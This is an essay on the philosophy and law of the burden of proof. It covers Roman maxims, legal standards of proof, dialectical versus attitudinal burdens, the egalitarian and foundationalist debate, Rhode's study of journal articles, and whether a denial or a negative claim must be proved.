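# Who bears the burden of proof: the party who asserts a claim or the party who denies it

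## What a burden of proof is

A burden of proof is an obligation to support a position, with some consequence for failing to do so. Courts assign these burdens by rule, and people also appeal to them in ordinary arguments, often when the argument has stalled. Suppose Ruth tells her neighbour Colin that their village church stands on the site of a Roman temple. Colin denies it and says that she should prove it. Ruth answers that everyone in the village has always known about the temple, so he should prove it was never there. Neither has any evidence to hand. They now also disagree about which of them loses the argument if the conversation ends here.

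An old maxim supports Colin. In *Digest XXII, 3, 2*, the Roman jurist Paulus wrote *ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat*, meaning that proof lies on the one who speaks, not on the one who denies. The Digest is the collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. A related maxim of Roman law, *semper necessitas probandi incumbit illi qui agit*, places the necessity of proof on the one who brings the action. The two maxims usually pick out the same person, since plaintiffs mostly affirm things and defendants mostly deny them. They pick out different people when a defendant admits that he borrowed money but says he has paid it back. He did not bring the action, but he is affirming something, and the Roman jurists required him to prove it. They reconciled this with the second maxim by treating him as a plaintiff for that purpose. Some denials also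 required proof. Paulus held that anyone who denied that a son's release from his father's legal power had been lawful had to prove that it was unlawful.

The age of these maxims supports them less than it seems to. Lawyers often quote the first as a rule about *onus probandi*, the burden of proof, but Nieva-Fenoll (2022), in *Requiem for the Burden of Proof*, points out that the passage mentions only *probatio*, proof. On his reading, the Roman jurists were giving judges practical guidance about which party was likely to have the evidence. Medieval lawyers then turned this guidance into a formal institution, in which each litigant had to offer proof of every fact he listed and could lose at the outset if he offered none. Judges mostly counted pieces of evidence, and two witnesses or one public document made a full proof. Modern judges weigh all the evidence together, whichever side supplied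 it, so Nieva-Fenoll concludes that the burden of proof no longer serves a useful purpose. That conclusion seems hasty, because a judge who has weighed everything may still be unsure and has to rule for one of the parties.

### Three stances towards a claim

Ruth asserts that there was a temple on the site. Another person might assert that there was no temple, and someone else might withhold judgement and ask Ruth for her reasons. In ordinary English, both are called "deniers", and much of the dispute about the burden of proof depends on which is meant. The first maxim is easy to accept for someone who withholds judgement, since that person has made no claim about the site. Colin, though, said that no temple stood there, so he made a claim of his own as well as denying Ruth's.

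Ancient advocates exploited the difference between denying a claim and making one. Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), considers an accused man whose whole defence is "Prove that the man was killed." The burden then falls solely on the accuser. The accused may raise a few suspicions of his own, but only in the vaguest terms, because once he makes a definite assertion he has to prove it or risk losing the case.

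In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) builds the same difference into a theory of dialogue. In what he calls a dispute, each party holds a thesis that negates the other's, so both carry a burden. In a "weakly opposed" difference of opinion, one party tries to prove a thesis and the other only tries to cast doubt on the attempt, so only the first carries a burden. Problems arise when someone moves from the second situation to the first without noticing. Someone who goes from not being committed to P to being committed to not-P because nobody has proved P is arguing from ignorance. Walton does not think this is always a mistake. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a spy, an investigating commission may reasonably conclude, tentatively, that he is not one. Whether such a conclusion is reasonable depends largely on how thoroughly people have looked for evidence, and nobody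 has looked in Colin's case.

Someone who withholds judgment can also end up making a claim. If Colin says instead that nobody today could know what stood under the church, he is making a claim about the evidence, and he needs grounds for it just as Ruth needs grounds for hers.

### The parts of a burden

A full description of a burden of proof states who bears it, what standard the support must meet, and what happens if the support falls short. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) takes up and extends an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest if and only if he learns that the property is profitable. If everybody stays silent, M keeps his money and B wins. So A bears the burden, the standard is whatever it takes to persuade M to invest, and if A fails, M does not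 invest. That outcome is the default position, the one that prevails if nobody meets a burden. B does not have to show that the property is a bad investment, because leaving M in doubt is enough. Wigmore therefore called the burden a risk of nonpersuasion. B still takes a risk by saying nothing, because B cannot tell how weak an argument might be enough to persuade M.

The standard of proof, meaning how strong the support must be, can vary while the bearer stays the same. Ross (2024), in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, describes the two main legal standards in the English-speaking world. In most civil cases a party must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which lawyers commonly take to mean "more likely than not". In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For example, a person may think it more likely than not that a sometimes unreliable friend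 will turn up for a beer at seven, and still have reasonable doubts about it. American courts also use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some civil matters. Because the standards differ, a criminal court can acquit a person of sexual assault and a civil court can then hold the same person liable for it without contradiction.

The consequence of failing to meet the burden matters just as much. If the prosecution falls short of its standard, the court must acquit, even if the judge or jury thinks there is a good chance that the accused did it. The court then acts as if not-P were true, although nobody has shown that it is. People want to borrow this feature of legal burdens more often than any other for arguments outside court, but it does not transfer easily. A court has to decide by the end of the trial, whereas Ruth and Colin can leave the question of the temple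 open indefinitely.

A standard can also be relative to a starting point. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, in which the audience voted on a controversial question before and after two speakers argued it. The speaker who moved the vote in his direction won. In Walton's formal version, each speaker's score is the final plausibility of his thesis minus its initial plausibility, with any loss counted as zero, and the higher score wins. If neither speaker gains anything, neither has met the burden. An unpopular thesis starts with lower plausibility, but its defender can win without making it as plausible as the popular one if he raises its plausibility more than his opponent raises that of the other thesis.

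Lawyers also split the burden of proof into two obligations. The burden of production is the obligation to offer enough evidence on an issue for the jury to consider it. A party who fails to do so can lose the issue when the judge decides it without the jury. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince whoever decides the case, to the required standard, and it matters once the jury has heard everything and must reach a verdict. A prosecutor with one shaky eyewitness might meet the first burden but not the second. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* explains that the burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial, while the burden of persuasion stays with the same party. The paper also distinguishes a tactical burden, which is a matter of prudence. A party may have no legal duty to answer but see that silence will probably lose the point. Colin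 would be in roughly that position if Ruth came back with an excavation report.

### Having reasons and giving them

In most arguments no judge decides whose turn it is, and a "burden of proof" can then mean either of two demands. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes them. An attitudinal burden requires a person to have enough evidence for an attitude she holds, whether or not she ever states it. A dialectical burden requires her to give reasons for a position in a discussion. The paper compares the difference to visa rules. A foreigner in the United States must have a visa at all times, but she has to show it only on certain occasions, such as arrival at the airport.

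The burden of having grounds for a belief and the burden of arguing for it can each exist without the other. Someone who believes that he is in pain needs grounds for the belief, which he presumably has, but he need not argue for it if nobody raises the subject. Conversely, someone who knows that he is not in pain might have to argue that he is, perhaps to show a third party how gullible his listener is.

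Only a dialectical burden, the requirement to produce reasons, can be discharged or shifted. The requirement to possess evidence continues even after someone satisfies it. If Ruth finds a good excavation report, she has the evidence she needs for her belief, but she goes on needing it, and if the report turns out to be a forgery, she no longer meets the requirement. Finding the report also doesn't transfer her requirement to Colin, who already needed evidence for his own beliefs. A requirement to produce reasons is different because it calls for an act, which a person can complete. In Aijaz and colleagues' example, a drill sergeant insists that a soldier is not in pain, and the soldier reminds him that a girder fell on him. The soldier has then discharged his burden, and if the sergeant persists, it is the sergeant's turn to give a reason.

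One could define "burden" more narrowly, so that people carry one only while they lack the evidence they need. Aijaz and colleagues doubt that most writers mean this, since those writers also seem to allow that a person with no evidence may sometimes carry no burden. The narrower definition rules that out, but the dialectical conception permits it.

A claim about burdens can mean very different things depending on whether the burden is attitudinal or dialectical. The philosopher William Lycan held that possibility is the default, and that anyone who calls something impossible must argue for it unless the impossibility is obvious. If he means an attitudinal burden, then one may believe something to be possible without any evidence, which Aijaz and colleagues call very controversial. The claim is much milder if the burden is dialectical. It then means that, as the debate now stands, those who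 think the thing possible need not add to their case until an opponent says something new.

The claim that the Earth is an oblate spheroid, a sphere slightly flattened at the poles, illustrates both burdens. An astronomer may rely on this claim while working out something else. Its supporters and detractors, however, need evidence of the same quality. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one, so evidence that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and where truth is the only aim there is no basis for holding one side to a stricter standard. Aijaz and colleagues agree here with Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury, who argue that burdens are normally equal in inquiries that aim only at truth. Supporters of the oblate spheroid have a far better case, because they have Newtonian arguments that are unlikely to fail, but having more evidence does not lower the amount they need.

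The dialectical burden is still uneven. Nobody normally expects an astronomer to demonstrate the shape of the Earth, but anyone who rejects the accepted view has to say why. This is partly because inquiry would be very slow if every participant had to repeat old experiments before using their results. Aijaz and colleagues add that an astronomer who had to defend the claim on the spot would offer only a handful of arguments. The participants would then have to base their confidence on those arguments, although the full body of support is much larger. So the astronomer does not normally have to answer a bare challenge, which demands reasons for the claim without giving any reason to doubt it.

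This arrangement also protects people who have no good evidence. If a normally reliable person reports that it is raining after barely glancing out of the window, Aijaz and colleagues think that the burden arguably still falls on whoever doubts the report, even if the doubter suspects that the glance was careless. How tolerable this is must depend on how often plausible claims from reliable people turn out to be well founded, and on whether doubters who give a reason are listened to.

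It also casts doubt on the maxims. People carry an attitudinal burden for what they believe even if they never state it, and they can assert the obvious without taking on much of a dialectical burden. On this account, speaking alone does not settle who must give reasons, and writers on the subject have proposed several other grounds besides assertion.

On the simplest account, whoever asserts a claim vouches for its truth and should defend it on request. Some writers look to the form of the claim, so that a person who says a thing exists has to show it, and a person who says it does not exist need not argue until then. On a probabilistic view, the burden falls on whoever holds the position that was less likely before the evidence under discussion came in. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, relied on presumption, a claim's entitlement to stand until someone gives sufficient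 reason against it, and later writers have often extended this to whatever a community already accepts. Others consider the harm an error would do, and would ask someone to establish that a ladder is safe before climbing it, but ask nobody to establish that it is dangerous. The burden can also fall on the party with better access to the evidence, which is why tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their own income.

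## The rule that whoever asserts a claim must defend it

People assert things partly so that others can act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* lists sharing information and coordinating action among the uses of assertion, and both usually depend on the hearer taking the speaker's word. Suppose Ruth tells a visitor that the last bus leaves at six, and he plans his afternoon around that. If she was guessing, he may have to walk home. So he has good reason to ask how she knows, and since she invited him to rely on her, she ought to have an answer or take the claim back. She would owe him much less if she had only wondered aloud when the last bus left.

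Many philosophers, following Charles Sanders Peirce, describe asserting something as committing oneself to its truth. *Assertions Only?* (Bronner, 2013) discusses the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of this commitment, in which a speaker becomes responsible for showing that she is entitled to her claim if someone questions that entitlement. Bronner compares this to promising to return an umbrella, which also commits the speaker to doing something later.

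Reliance explains why Ruth owes the visitor an answer, but it is less clear that she owes one to somebody who never meant to rely on her and only wants to see her struggle. It is also unclear whether asking "why?" is enough to bring an entitlement into question, or whether the questioner needs a reason for asking.

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst wrote the best-known version of this rule. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, treats argument as a procedure in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion through critical testing. They published seventeen rules for such discussions in 1984 and later reduced them to ten. *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) quotes the first few of the ten. The first rule forbids the parties to prevent each other from advancing or doubting standpoints. The second is the burden-of-proof rule: "A party who advances a standpoint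 is obliged to defend it if asked".

The rule covers fewer assertions than it seems to. According to van Eemeren and Houtlosser's *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (2001), a party must defend an assertion only if it puts forward a standpoint, or gives a reason for one and the other party challenges that reason. Other assertions state starting points that both parties accept, and nobody has to defend those. *The Opening Stage* (2009) describes how, before they argue, the parties consider whether they have enough common ground to make the attempt worthwhile and agree on who will defend, who will question and what both will take as given. Ruth and Colin might agree that there was a Roman town nearby and that medieval builders often reused old sites. Ruth could then use both points in her case for the temple, and Colin could not simply withdraw his agreement when he saw that they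 supported her case.

The obligation lasts until the defender has met it or retracted the standpoint. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser add that she need not defend the standpoint again to the same opponent from the same starting points. The opponent takes on no burden by asking critical questions, however serious, but it is a fallacy to keep repeating questions that the defender has already answered satisfactorily. Defenders can unfairly avoid the burden by presenting a standpoint as self-evident ("It is clear that...") or by wording it so that nothing could count against it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's example is "The Frenchman is essentially intolerant", which a speaker can maintain however many tolerant Frenchmen the other party points to.

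They justify the rule on grounds of method. Two people cannot test a standpoint if the one who holds it refuses to defend it. They don't claim that a speaker who refuses is acting immorally or holds an unreasonable belief. Their justification therefore applies most directly to people who have already decided to settle a disagreement by arguing, and gives much less support to a rule for every conversation in which somebody asserts something.

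### Egalitarianism and foundationalism

Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, defends the general rule, which he calls dialectical egalitarianism. Under this rule, speakers must defend any proposition they assert if someone in the discussion challenges it, and must withdraw it if they cannot or will not do so. The opposing view, dialectical foundationalism, holds that some propositions need no defence against a mere request for reasons. Rescorla counts Jonathan Adler, Brandom, Adam Leite and Michael Williams among its supporters. He counts van Eemeren and Grootendorst among the egalitarians, along with the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, who suspended judgement about nearly everything.

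Foundationalists think that there are what Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, calls privileged propositions, and egalitarians think that there are none. Suppose that A asserts P, and that B questions P without asserting either P or not-P. P is privileged if A has to support or withdraw it when, and only when, B supports not-P.

Rhode's example is the claim that the sky is blue by day. Suppose Ruth asserts this and Colin makes a bare challenge, asking why he should believe it without giving any reason for doubt. On the egalitarian view, Ruth must now give him a reason or withdraw the claim. On the foundationalist view, assuming that the claim is privileged, she may do neither until he offers some evidence that the sky is another colour. If he offers such evidence, both views require her to respond. They also agree about claims that nobody thinks are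 privileged. If Ruth asserts that her cousin has bought a yacht and Colin merely asks "how do you know?", she must give a reason or withdraw the claim on either view.

Rhode's definition seems slightly too narrow. Colin might have a reason to doubt Ruth that is not evidence for the opposite claim, such as that she has been indoors with the curtains drawn all week. This does not support the view that the sky is green, so Ruth could ignore it if the definition is read literally. But most foundationalists would presumably want her to answer, since they object to people who ask for reasons without having any of their own.

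Williams makes this complaint central to his account of knowledge, the default-and-challenge model. He contrasts it with a "prior grounding" model, on which a person is entitled to a belief only if she already has adequate grounds for it. The prior grounding model lets the sceptic demand anyone's grounds for a belief without having any grounds for the challenge. Williams thinks entitlement works more like the presumption of innocence in a criminal court. A speaker has it by default, but loses it if somebody gives her a specific reason to think that she is wrong or unreliable and she cannot answer it. The challenger must therefore give such a reason before the speaker has to defend her claim.

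Rescorla distinguishes eight kinds of claim that people have thought to be privileged. Rhode gives an example of each:

- reports of one's own state of mind: "I feel happy"
- reports of what one perceives: "I see a ship"
- autobiographical reports: "I have never been to Tasmania"
- reports about one's immediate surroundings: "The armchair in front of me is burning"
- basic knowledge in a particular community: "The Earth is flat"
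- things that people everywhere know: "The sky is blue by day"
- simple truths about what a concept includes: "All kangaroos are animals"
- basic truths of logic and mathematics: "1 − 1 = 0"

The flat Earth is on the list because a claim can be privileged without being true. In a community where everyone believes the Earth is flat, a member who says so would not have to defend the claim until somebody gave a reason against it. When Ruth said that everyone in the village had always known about the temple, she was in effect claiming this privilege for her claim about it.

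No single reason seems to justify exempting all eight kinds of claim. Nobody is in a better position than the speaker to know whether she feels happy. Anybody can see whether the armchair is burning, so a listener can check more easily by looking than by asking for an argument. Any premise the speaker might cite for 1 − 1 = 0 is likely to be less certain than the claim itself. A foundationalist who offers only the list has not explained how to tell whether a ninth kind belongs on it.

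### Endless requests for reasons

The most familiar objection to egalitarianism is that it lets a questioner go on for ever. In Bronner's illustration, Abe says that it looks like rain tomorrow, and Bea asks why he thinks that is true. He says the weatherman said so, and she asks why he thinks *that* is true. He says he saw the man say it on television, and she asks again. Each answer is a new assertion, so the egalitarian rule lets Bea challenge it too. Klein, in *Infinitism*, describes the same problem for reasons in general. A person gives reason r1 for a belief, r2 for r1, and r3 for r2. The series either continues without end, returns to an earlier reason, which makes the argument circular, or stops at a reason that no further reason supports.

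Sextus Empiricus, the ancient writer who is the main source for Pyrrhonian scepticism, argued that anyone who claims to have a true proof must prove that it is true, then prove that the second proof is true, and so on without end. Nobody can prove infinitely many things, so he concluded that nobody can know that anything is true. If egalitarianism led to this conclusion, most people would take that as a reason to reject egalitarianism.

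Rescorla thinks that it does not. For one thing, the egalitarian rule requires Abe to defend his claim only if somebody challenges it, and very few people challenge every answer they get. Rescorla says that those who do merely illustrate "the unfortunate fact that there is simply no reasoning with some people".

Rescorla's more important reply distinguishes having a justified belief from justifying it to another person. Abe may be justified in believing that there is a cat on the sofa because he can see it, even though he cannot share his visual experience with Bea. If he fails to convince her, his belief may still be justified. Rescorla can therefore be an egalitarian about conversation, who thinks that no assertion is exempt from challenge, and a foundationalist about justification, who thinks that chains of justification can end in beliefs that need no further support. In Aijaz and colleagues'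 terms, Abe can satisfy his attitudinal burden without being able to discharge his dialectical burden to Bea's satisfaction.

This seems a good answer to the sceptical objection. To conclude that Abe lacks knowledge because he fails to convince Bea, the sceptic must also assume that people may believe only what they can defend against every challenger. As Rhode points out, egalitarians have no obvious reason to accept this.

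A smaller remaining problem is that a determined questioner can get any claim removed from a discussion without giving a reason against it. Under the rule, Abe must defend his claim about the rain or withdraw it, so he has to withdraw it when he runs out of answers or patience. Yet he is still justified in believing it, and anyone listening would still be wise to take an umbrella. Rhode replies that egalitarians don't regard this as a problem, so calling it one begs the question. But if a rule allows anybody to halt a useful discussion at will, that counts against the rule whether or not its supporters mind.

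Pragma-dialectics handles the problem better, because a defence can stop once it reaches something the other party accepts. If Bea accepts that the television forecast is usually right, Abe has finished. If she accepts nothing, they have no common ground and no point in starting. But a successful defence may show only that two people shared an assumption. Frank Zenker of Lund University raised a similar objection to Rescorla in a conference talk, which The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3* summarises. If speakers may choose their reasons according to what a particular community accepts, they can reach agreement that has no connection to truth. Rescorla could answer that a speaker's own justification is a separate matter, but then onlookers learn less about whether to believe her when she meets a challenge.

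Bronner suggests that a speaker can also stop the questions by showing the questioner something, though nearly everyone in the debate assumes that an assertion can only be defended with another assertion. If he says that his pocket watch is broken and somebody asks why they should think so, he can show them its smashed face. The questioner can still raise new doubts, but can't ask why the watch is true, because a watch can't be true or false.

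He applies the point to Rescorla's story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told Steuermann that he had written an essay to demonstrate why nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did play it from memory. The man thought for a moment, then accused him of lying. Rescorla thinks that if Steuermann wants to continue the argument, it is up to him to establish his claim. Bronner observes that Steuermann could do so by playing the music from memory.

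This works only for claims that one can check by looking or listening, and even then Bea can ask why the watch is *relevant*. Bronner accepts that such questions could go on indefinitely. An egalitarian could reply that the rule covers only assertions, so nobody has to defend a watch, but Bronner thinks this goes against the spirit of the view. Infinitists such as Klein are less troubled by an endless series. Klein holds that a person would need an infinite chain of reasons for the fullest possible justification, but not for knowledge. Inusah (2020), in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, argues that infinitism is also the best answer to the regress in conversation.

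### Refusing to answer

The other main objection is that some challenges are absurd. Rescorla imagines introducing himself to a stranger at a cocktail party. The stranger asks how he knows that his name is Michael and tells him to justify the assertion. Rescorla plainly seems to owe the stranger no justification, yet the egalitarian rule appears to require one.

Rescorla agrees that he would decline to answer, but he describes this as declining to enter into reasoned discourse, the activity of assessing claims by exchanging arguments. The egalitarian rule binds only people who are engaged in reasoned discourse, so he has not broken it, just as someone who refuses a game of chess does not break the rules of chess.

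Aijaz and colleagues alter the story so that Rescorla has already entered a discussion. A visitor comes to the door and asks for Michael. The host, who has not met Rescorla, announces the request to the guests, and Rescorla says, "My name is Michael." He is now helping to settle who the visitor wants, and examining his evidence about his own name would waste everybody's time. Aijaz and colleagues say that either he has no significant dialectical burden or he is not engaged in reasoned discourse *about his name*. They think it does not matter which description one chooses.

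Rescorla's refusal to defend his claim does seem to matter at the door. At the cocktail party he can walk away and the matter is closed, but here he wants the host to keep relying on a claim he refuses to defend, which is more like declining to justify a chess move while insisting that it stay on the board. A strict egalitarian has to say that he should either defend the claim or withdraw it, and withdrawing it would be silly, so the foundationalist verdict fits this case better.

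The egalitarian can still say that the burden exists but is very light, since he could show the host his driving licence. This brings the two sides quite close together. Aijaz and colleagues themselves hold that the weight of a dialectical burden depends partly on how easy it is to meet and how pressing the demand is. They give the same treatment to another of Rescorla's cases, a challenge to "I have a physical body". In ordinary conversation the speaker's burden is light, and the challenger must first explain himself. The burden may be heavy in a metaphysics seminar, where somebody has a reason for raising the question.

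Rhode says that the absurdity of the stranger's question proves nothing, because egalitarians deny that such questions are improper and an argument that assumes otherwise is circular. By that standard, no counterexample could count against a rule, since whoever defends the rule can always deny the verdict. A better reply is that the question may be odd for other reasons. It is rude, and the stranger probably does not mean it. Without those features, the question is no longer odd. A bank clerk with no particular reason to suspect a customer may still ask him to prove that his name is Michael, and he will look for his passport without feeling that she has violated a norm of conversation.

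The bank clerk case is hard for foundationalists to explain, as the visitor at the door is for egalitarians. Both cases make sense if the obligation depends on what the people in the conversation are trying to do. Aijaz and colleagues compare most claims about dialectical burdens to a rule of thumb such as "if somebody asks you a question, answer that question immediately". This is usually good advice, but a lecturer may sensibly collect several questions first. Aijaz and colleagues accept something close to the egalitarian rule for one kind of discussion. When people acknowledge that they disagree and are all committed to reaching a common view by rational deliberation, anyone who takes a position on the disputed matter should be ready to defend it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst designed their rule for discussions of this kind.

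On this view, the burden of proof depends on who has to reach agreement. If Steuermann and the man who called him a liar are trying to find the truth together, Steuermann must offer some evidence. If onlookers want to know whether anyone can play twelve-tone music from memory, they can take Steuermann's word, because he is a great pianist, and ignore the accusation.

### What philosophers are trying to do

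Rhode's study is the most ambitious attempt to settle the question by looking at what people in a particular field are trying to achieve. The answer matters a good deal to philosophers. Roderick Chisholm held that the burden of proof falls on anyone whose theory contradicts common sense. George Bealer held that philosophers are entitled to use intuitions as evidence until someone gives a reason to stop. In recent decades critics have questioned the use of intuitions and thought experiments, but Rhode observes that most philosophers have kept using them, as if these methods were privileged. If egalitarianism is correct, philosophers must either defend the methods or stop using them.

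Rhode rejects the existing arguments for both views. One of these is that philosophers may have a practical need for default positions, as courts do. Rhode answers that little of importance depends on when a philosophical question is resolved. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, is similarly pessimistic about borrowing from the law. He considers rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, the degree of belief in it or the consequences of error, and finds that none of them helps. He concludes that it is difficult to see how philosophers could resolve many of their most important issues. Rhode is more hopeful and proposes that philosophers adopt whichever rule best serves their actual aim.

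To find out what that aim is, Rhode took two rankings of philosophy journals by reputation and kept the 22 that appeared in the top 25 of both. Rhode then selected 110 articles, taking the third eligible one each journal published in 2006, 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2014 and leaving out special issues, symposia, discussion notes, reviews, editorials and satire.

Rhode then sorted the articles into seven types of dialogue distinguished by Walton and his colleagues. In an inquiry, people cooperate to prove or disprove a hypothesis conclusively. In a discovery dialogue, they look for the best explanation of something, and in a deliberation, they try to agree on what to do. In a persuasion dialogue, someone tries to get an opponent to give up his position and adopt hers. Rhode counts this as a change in what the opponent is willing to assert, whatever he privately believes. The remaining types are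 information-seeking, negotiation and eristic dialogue, which is roughly a quarrel.

A single article usually contains more than one type. Its author may inform readers about an old debate and then test a hypothesis, both to refute somebody. Rhode therefore identified the purpose of each paragraph and classified the article by the part that all the other parts served. Rhode demonstrates the method on a satirical article from outside the sample, whose pseudonymous author attacks "stoppism", the doctrine that a subway train is a local train because it makes local stops. The first part of the article explains the invented history of stoppism to prepare for the attack, which takes up the rest. Rhode classes the whole article as persuasion because the attack is adversarial, consists of a chain of arguments, and doesn't call for conclusive proof.

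Rhode classed 105 of the 110 articles (95.5%) as persuasion, 3 as inquiry and 2 as deliberation. Four of the five exceptions were in the philosophy of science, though 22 of the 26 articles in that field were also persuasion.

The sample is large enough for its purpose. If one treats it as random, the 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 98%. The coding is a bigger worry, because Rhode did all of it. As a check, Rhode reanalysed one randomly chosen article from each of the 22 journals and changed none of the results. That is evidence that Rhode applied the scheme consistently, but a second reader might have applied it differently.

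A second reader might well have done so, because the definitions make it easy for an article to count as persuasion. An inquiry has to aim at a proof so conclusive that nobody will later need to retract it, and few philosophers expect to achieve that. If a philosopher spends two years trying to find out whether a thesis is true and then publishes the best arguments she has found, she will probably count as trying to defeat an opponent. Rhode rejects the suggestion that philosophers seek knowledge through persuasion. Rhode calls it uncharitable because it would imply that they treat their own failure to defeat a hypothesis as evidence that the hypothesis is true. But if many capable critics have tried hard to refute a thesis and failed, that surely is some evidence for it.

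Rhode's own article also shows how much depends on the coder. Rhode argues at length that foundationalists are wrong, but classes the article as a deliberation because it recommends a policy and the arguments serve the recommendation, though many of the 105 articles presumably made recommendations too. This classification also lets Rhode say the article need not obey the rule it recommends, since the rule is meant for persuasion.

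### Opponents and onlookers

Suppose, though, that Rhode is right that philosophers aim to persuade. When a philosopher asserts P and her opponent questions it without giving a reason, she can insist that P is privileged and that he should accept it until he has an argument against it, or she can give him some support for P. Giving support is obviously more likely to persuade him. A philosopher who wants to persuade will therefore never gain by claiming privilege, and Rhode concludes that she must in practice behave as an egalitarian. Rhode extends this advice to all of analytic philosophy, because people often cannot tell what type of dialogue they are in and nearly all philosophical dialogue is persuasion. Rhode states explicitly that the advice is about how to reach a goal and does not apply to other fields.

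The comparison leaves out some of her options. She could ask her opponent why he doubts P, and an answer to his specific worry will probably persuade him better than a general defence. That would also bring her close to Williams's model, in which the challenger has to say what is wrong. If she has no support to give, egalitarianism requires her to withdraw P, but Rhode's argument gives her no motive to do so, because withdrawing P will not persuade anyone of it. If she only wants to win, she may do better to change the subject. So even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only half of the egalitarian rule, namely that one should give support when one has it.

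It also assumes, often falsely, that the person she wants to persuade is the person who asked. Van Eemeren and Andone note that parties to a dispute may be trying to convince each other or a neutral audience. Rhode mentions the other members of the opponent's party, but not people who belong to neither party.

If the audience consists of onlookers, what matters is whether *they* doubt P. Suppose a philosopher tells a lecture hall that other people have minds, and one man at the back asks her to prove it. If everyone else takes it for granted, a ten-minute proof will bore them, and a poor one may raise new doubts, so she does better to move on. If his question has made the others doubt the claim, she should answer it. How much onlookers hold an unanswered question against a speaker is an empirical matter, and researchers have run experiments on how people judge attempts to evade the burden.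 Either way, she now has a general reason to defend the claims that her audience doubts, rather than every claim that anyone questions, and can treat the rest as privileged for the time being. In practice this is much closer to foundationalism.

A journal article is usually more like a lecture than a conversation between two people. The philosopher being criticized may never change his mind, and the author may not expect him to. She has to satisfy referees and an editor, and then some undecided readers. Rhode describes how articles come to include objections from referees and other critics before publication, which supports the view that authors write for people other than their named opponents. The coding scheme has no separate category for writing aimed mainly at onlookers, so the 95.5% figure doesn't show how many of the authors were doing this.

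This matters for the conclusion Rhode most wants to draw, that the prudent course is to stop debating most of metaphysics. Rhode's later book, *The Burden of Proof upon Metaphysical Methods* (2023), argues from the egalitarian rule that philosophers must support any method that somebody questions, and that they cannot support the use of intuitions as evidence about the world beyond thought and language. But Rhode's starting point was that most philosophers go on relying on intuitions despite the criticism. An author whose only aim is to persuade those philosophers can go on relying on intuitions too.

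## Whether a denial carries a burden of its own

If everyone who asserts a claim must defend it, Colin owes Ruth a defence of his claim that no temple stood under the church. Many people would excuse him because they think only the person who says that something is so has to prove it. George Berkeley put this rule into a 1713 dialogue between Hylas, who believes in matter, and Philonous, who does not. By matter they mean a substance that exists outside all minds and underlies the things people see and touch. Hylas admits that he has no good reason to believe in it, but says he will keep believing, as long as the belief involves no absurdity, until Philonous gives good reasons against it. Philonous answers that "the Proof should lie on him who holds the Affirmative".

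Hylas has the weaker argument here. As Philonous points out later, a golden mountain and a centaur are possible too, and that is no reason to believe in them. But Philonous does not rely for long on his rule that whoever affirms a claim must prove it. When Hylas asks what reasons he has *not* to believe in matter, he replies that he needs none beyond seeing no reason to believe in it. That justifies him only in not believing. When Hylas then says that matter might still exist, Philonous says that it is impossible and that he has proved this from Hylas's own admissions. In the last dialogue he explains that he denies matter because he thinks the notion contradicts itself, not merely because he has no idea of it, since many things may exist of which nobody has any idea. So Philonous acts as if a denial needs an argument, even though his rule puts the burden on the person who affirms. He also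 makes affirmative claims, such as that trees go on existing when no human perceives them because God does, and Hylas could have used the rule to demand proof of those.

### Rewording a denial

To apply the affirmative rule, people must tell affirmations from denials, and the wording of a claim is a poor guide. A builder tells his listener the same thing whether he says that a ladder is "not safe", which is a denial, or "unsafe", which is an affirmation. "The Crimean War was faked", an example from Aijaz and colleagues, is an affirmative sentence that denies that a war took place. If Colin says that the church stands on ground where nobody had built before, he is affirming something about the site. Aijaz and colleagues treat a negative attitude to a claim as a positive attitude to its negation, so on their view a person needs evidence for it however it is described.

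A defender of the rule might ignore the grammar and place the burden on whoever claims that something exists, but that person is sometimes the one denying a claim. In the dispute over the temple, the burden would fall on Ruth, because one temple would make her claim true, whereas Colin's is true only if there is no temple anywhere under the church. But "Every ladder in the shed is safe" sounds affirmative, and it means that there is no unsafe ladder in the shed. Whoever asserts it has to check all the ladders, while whoever denies it needs to find only one unsafe ladder. Here the burden would fall on the person who denies the claim. Sinnott-Armstrong likewise rejects rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim.

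### Proving a negative

A better reason for exempting denials would be that nobody can prove them. "You can't prove a negative" is a common saying, and lawyers use the related term *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, for a legal requirement to prove something that a party cannot prove. The idea behind the name is that nobody could show that the devil does not exist, even though somebody might produce evidence that he does.

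But people often prove negatives. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. If there were one, we could multiply all the primes together and add one. The result would leave a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it would need a prime factor that was not on the list. A suspect can prove that he was not in Leeds on Tuesday night by showing that he was in a hospital in Madrid. Anyone can prove that there is no milk in the fridge by opening the door. Colin could prove his negative too, if archaeologists dug under the whole church and found only undisturbed clay. Nobody has dug, which is a difficulty for both him and Ruth.

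At ordinary standards, a thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence of absence, as in Walton's example of the suspected spy, and a simple probability calculation gives the strength of that evidence. The search could still be wrong, since the excavators could have missed something, or a carton of milk could be hidden behind the lettuce. But if "prove" means ruling out every possible error, nobody can prove that there *is* milk in the fridge either, because the carton might contain white paint. The saying that you can't prove a negative seems true only to people who hold negatives to a stricter standard.

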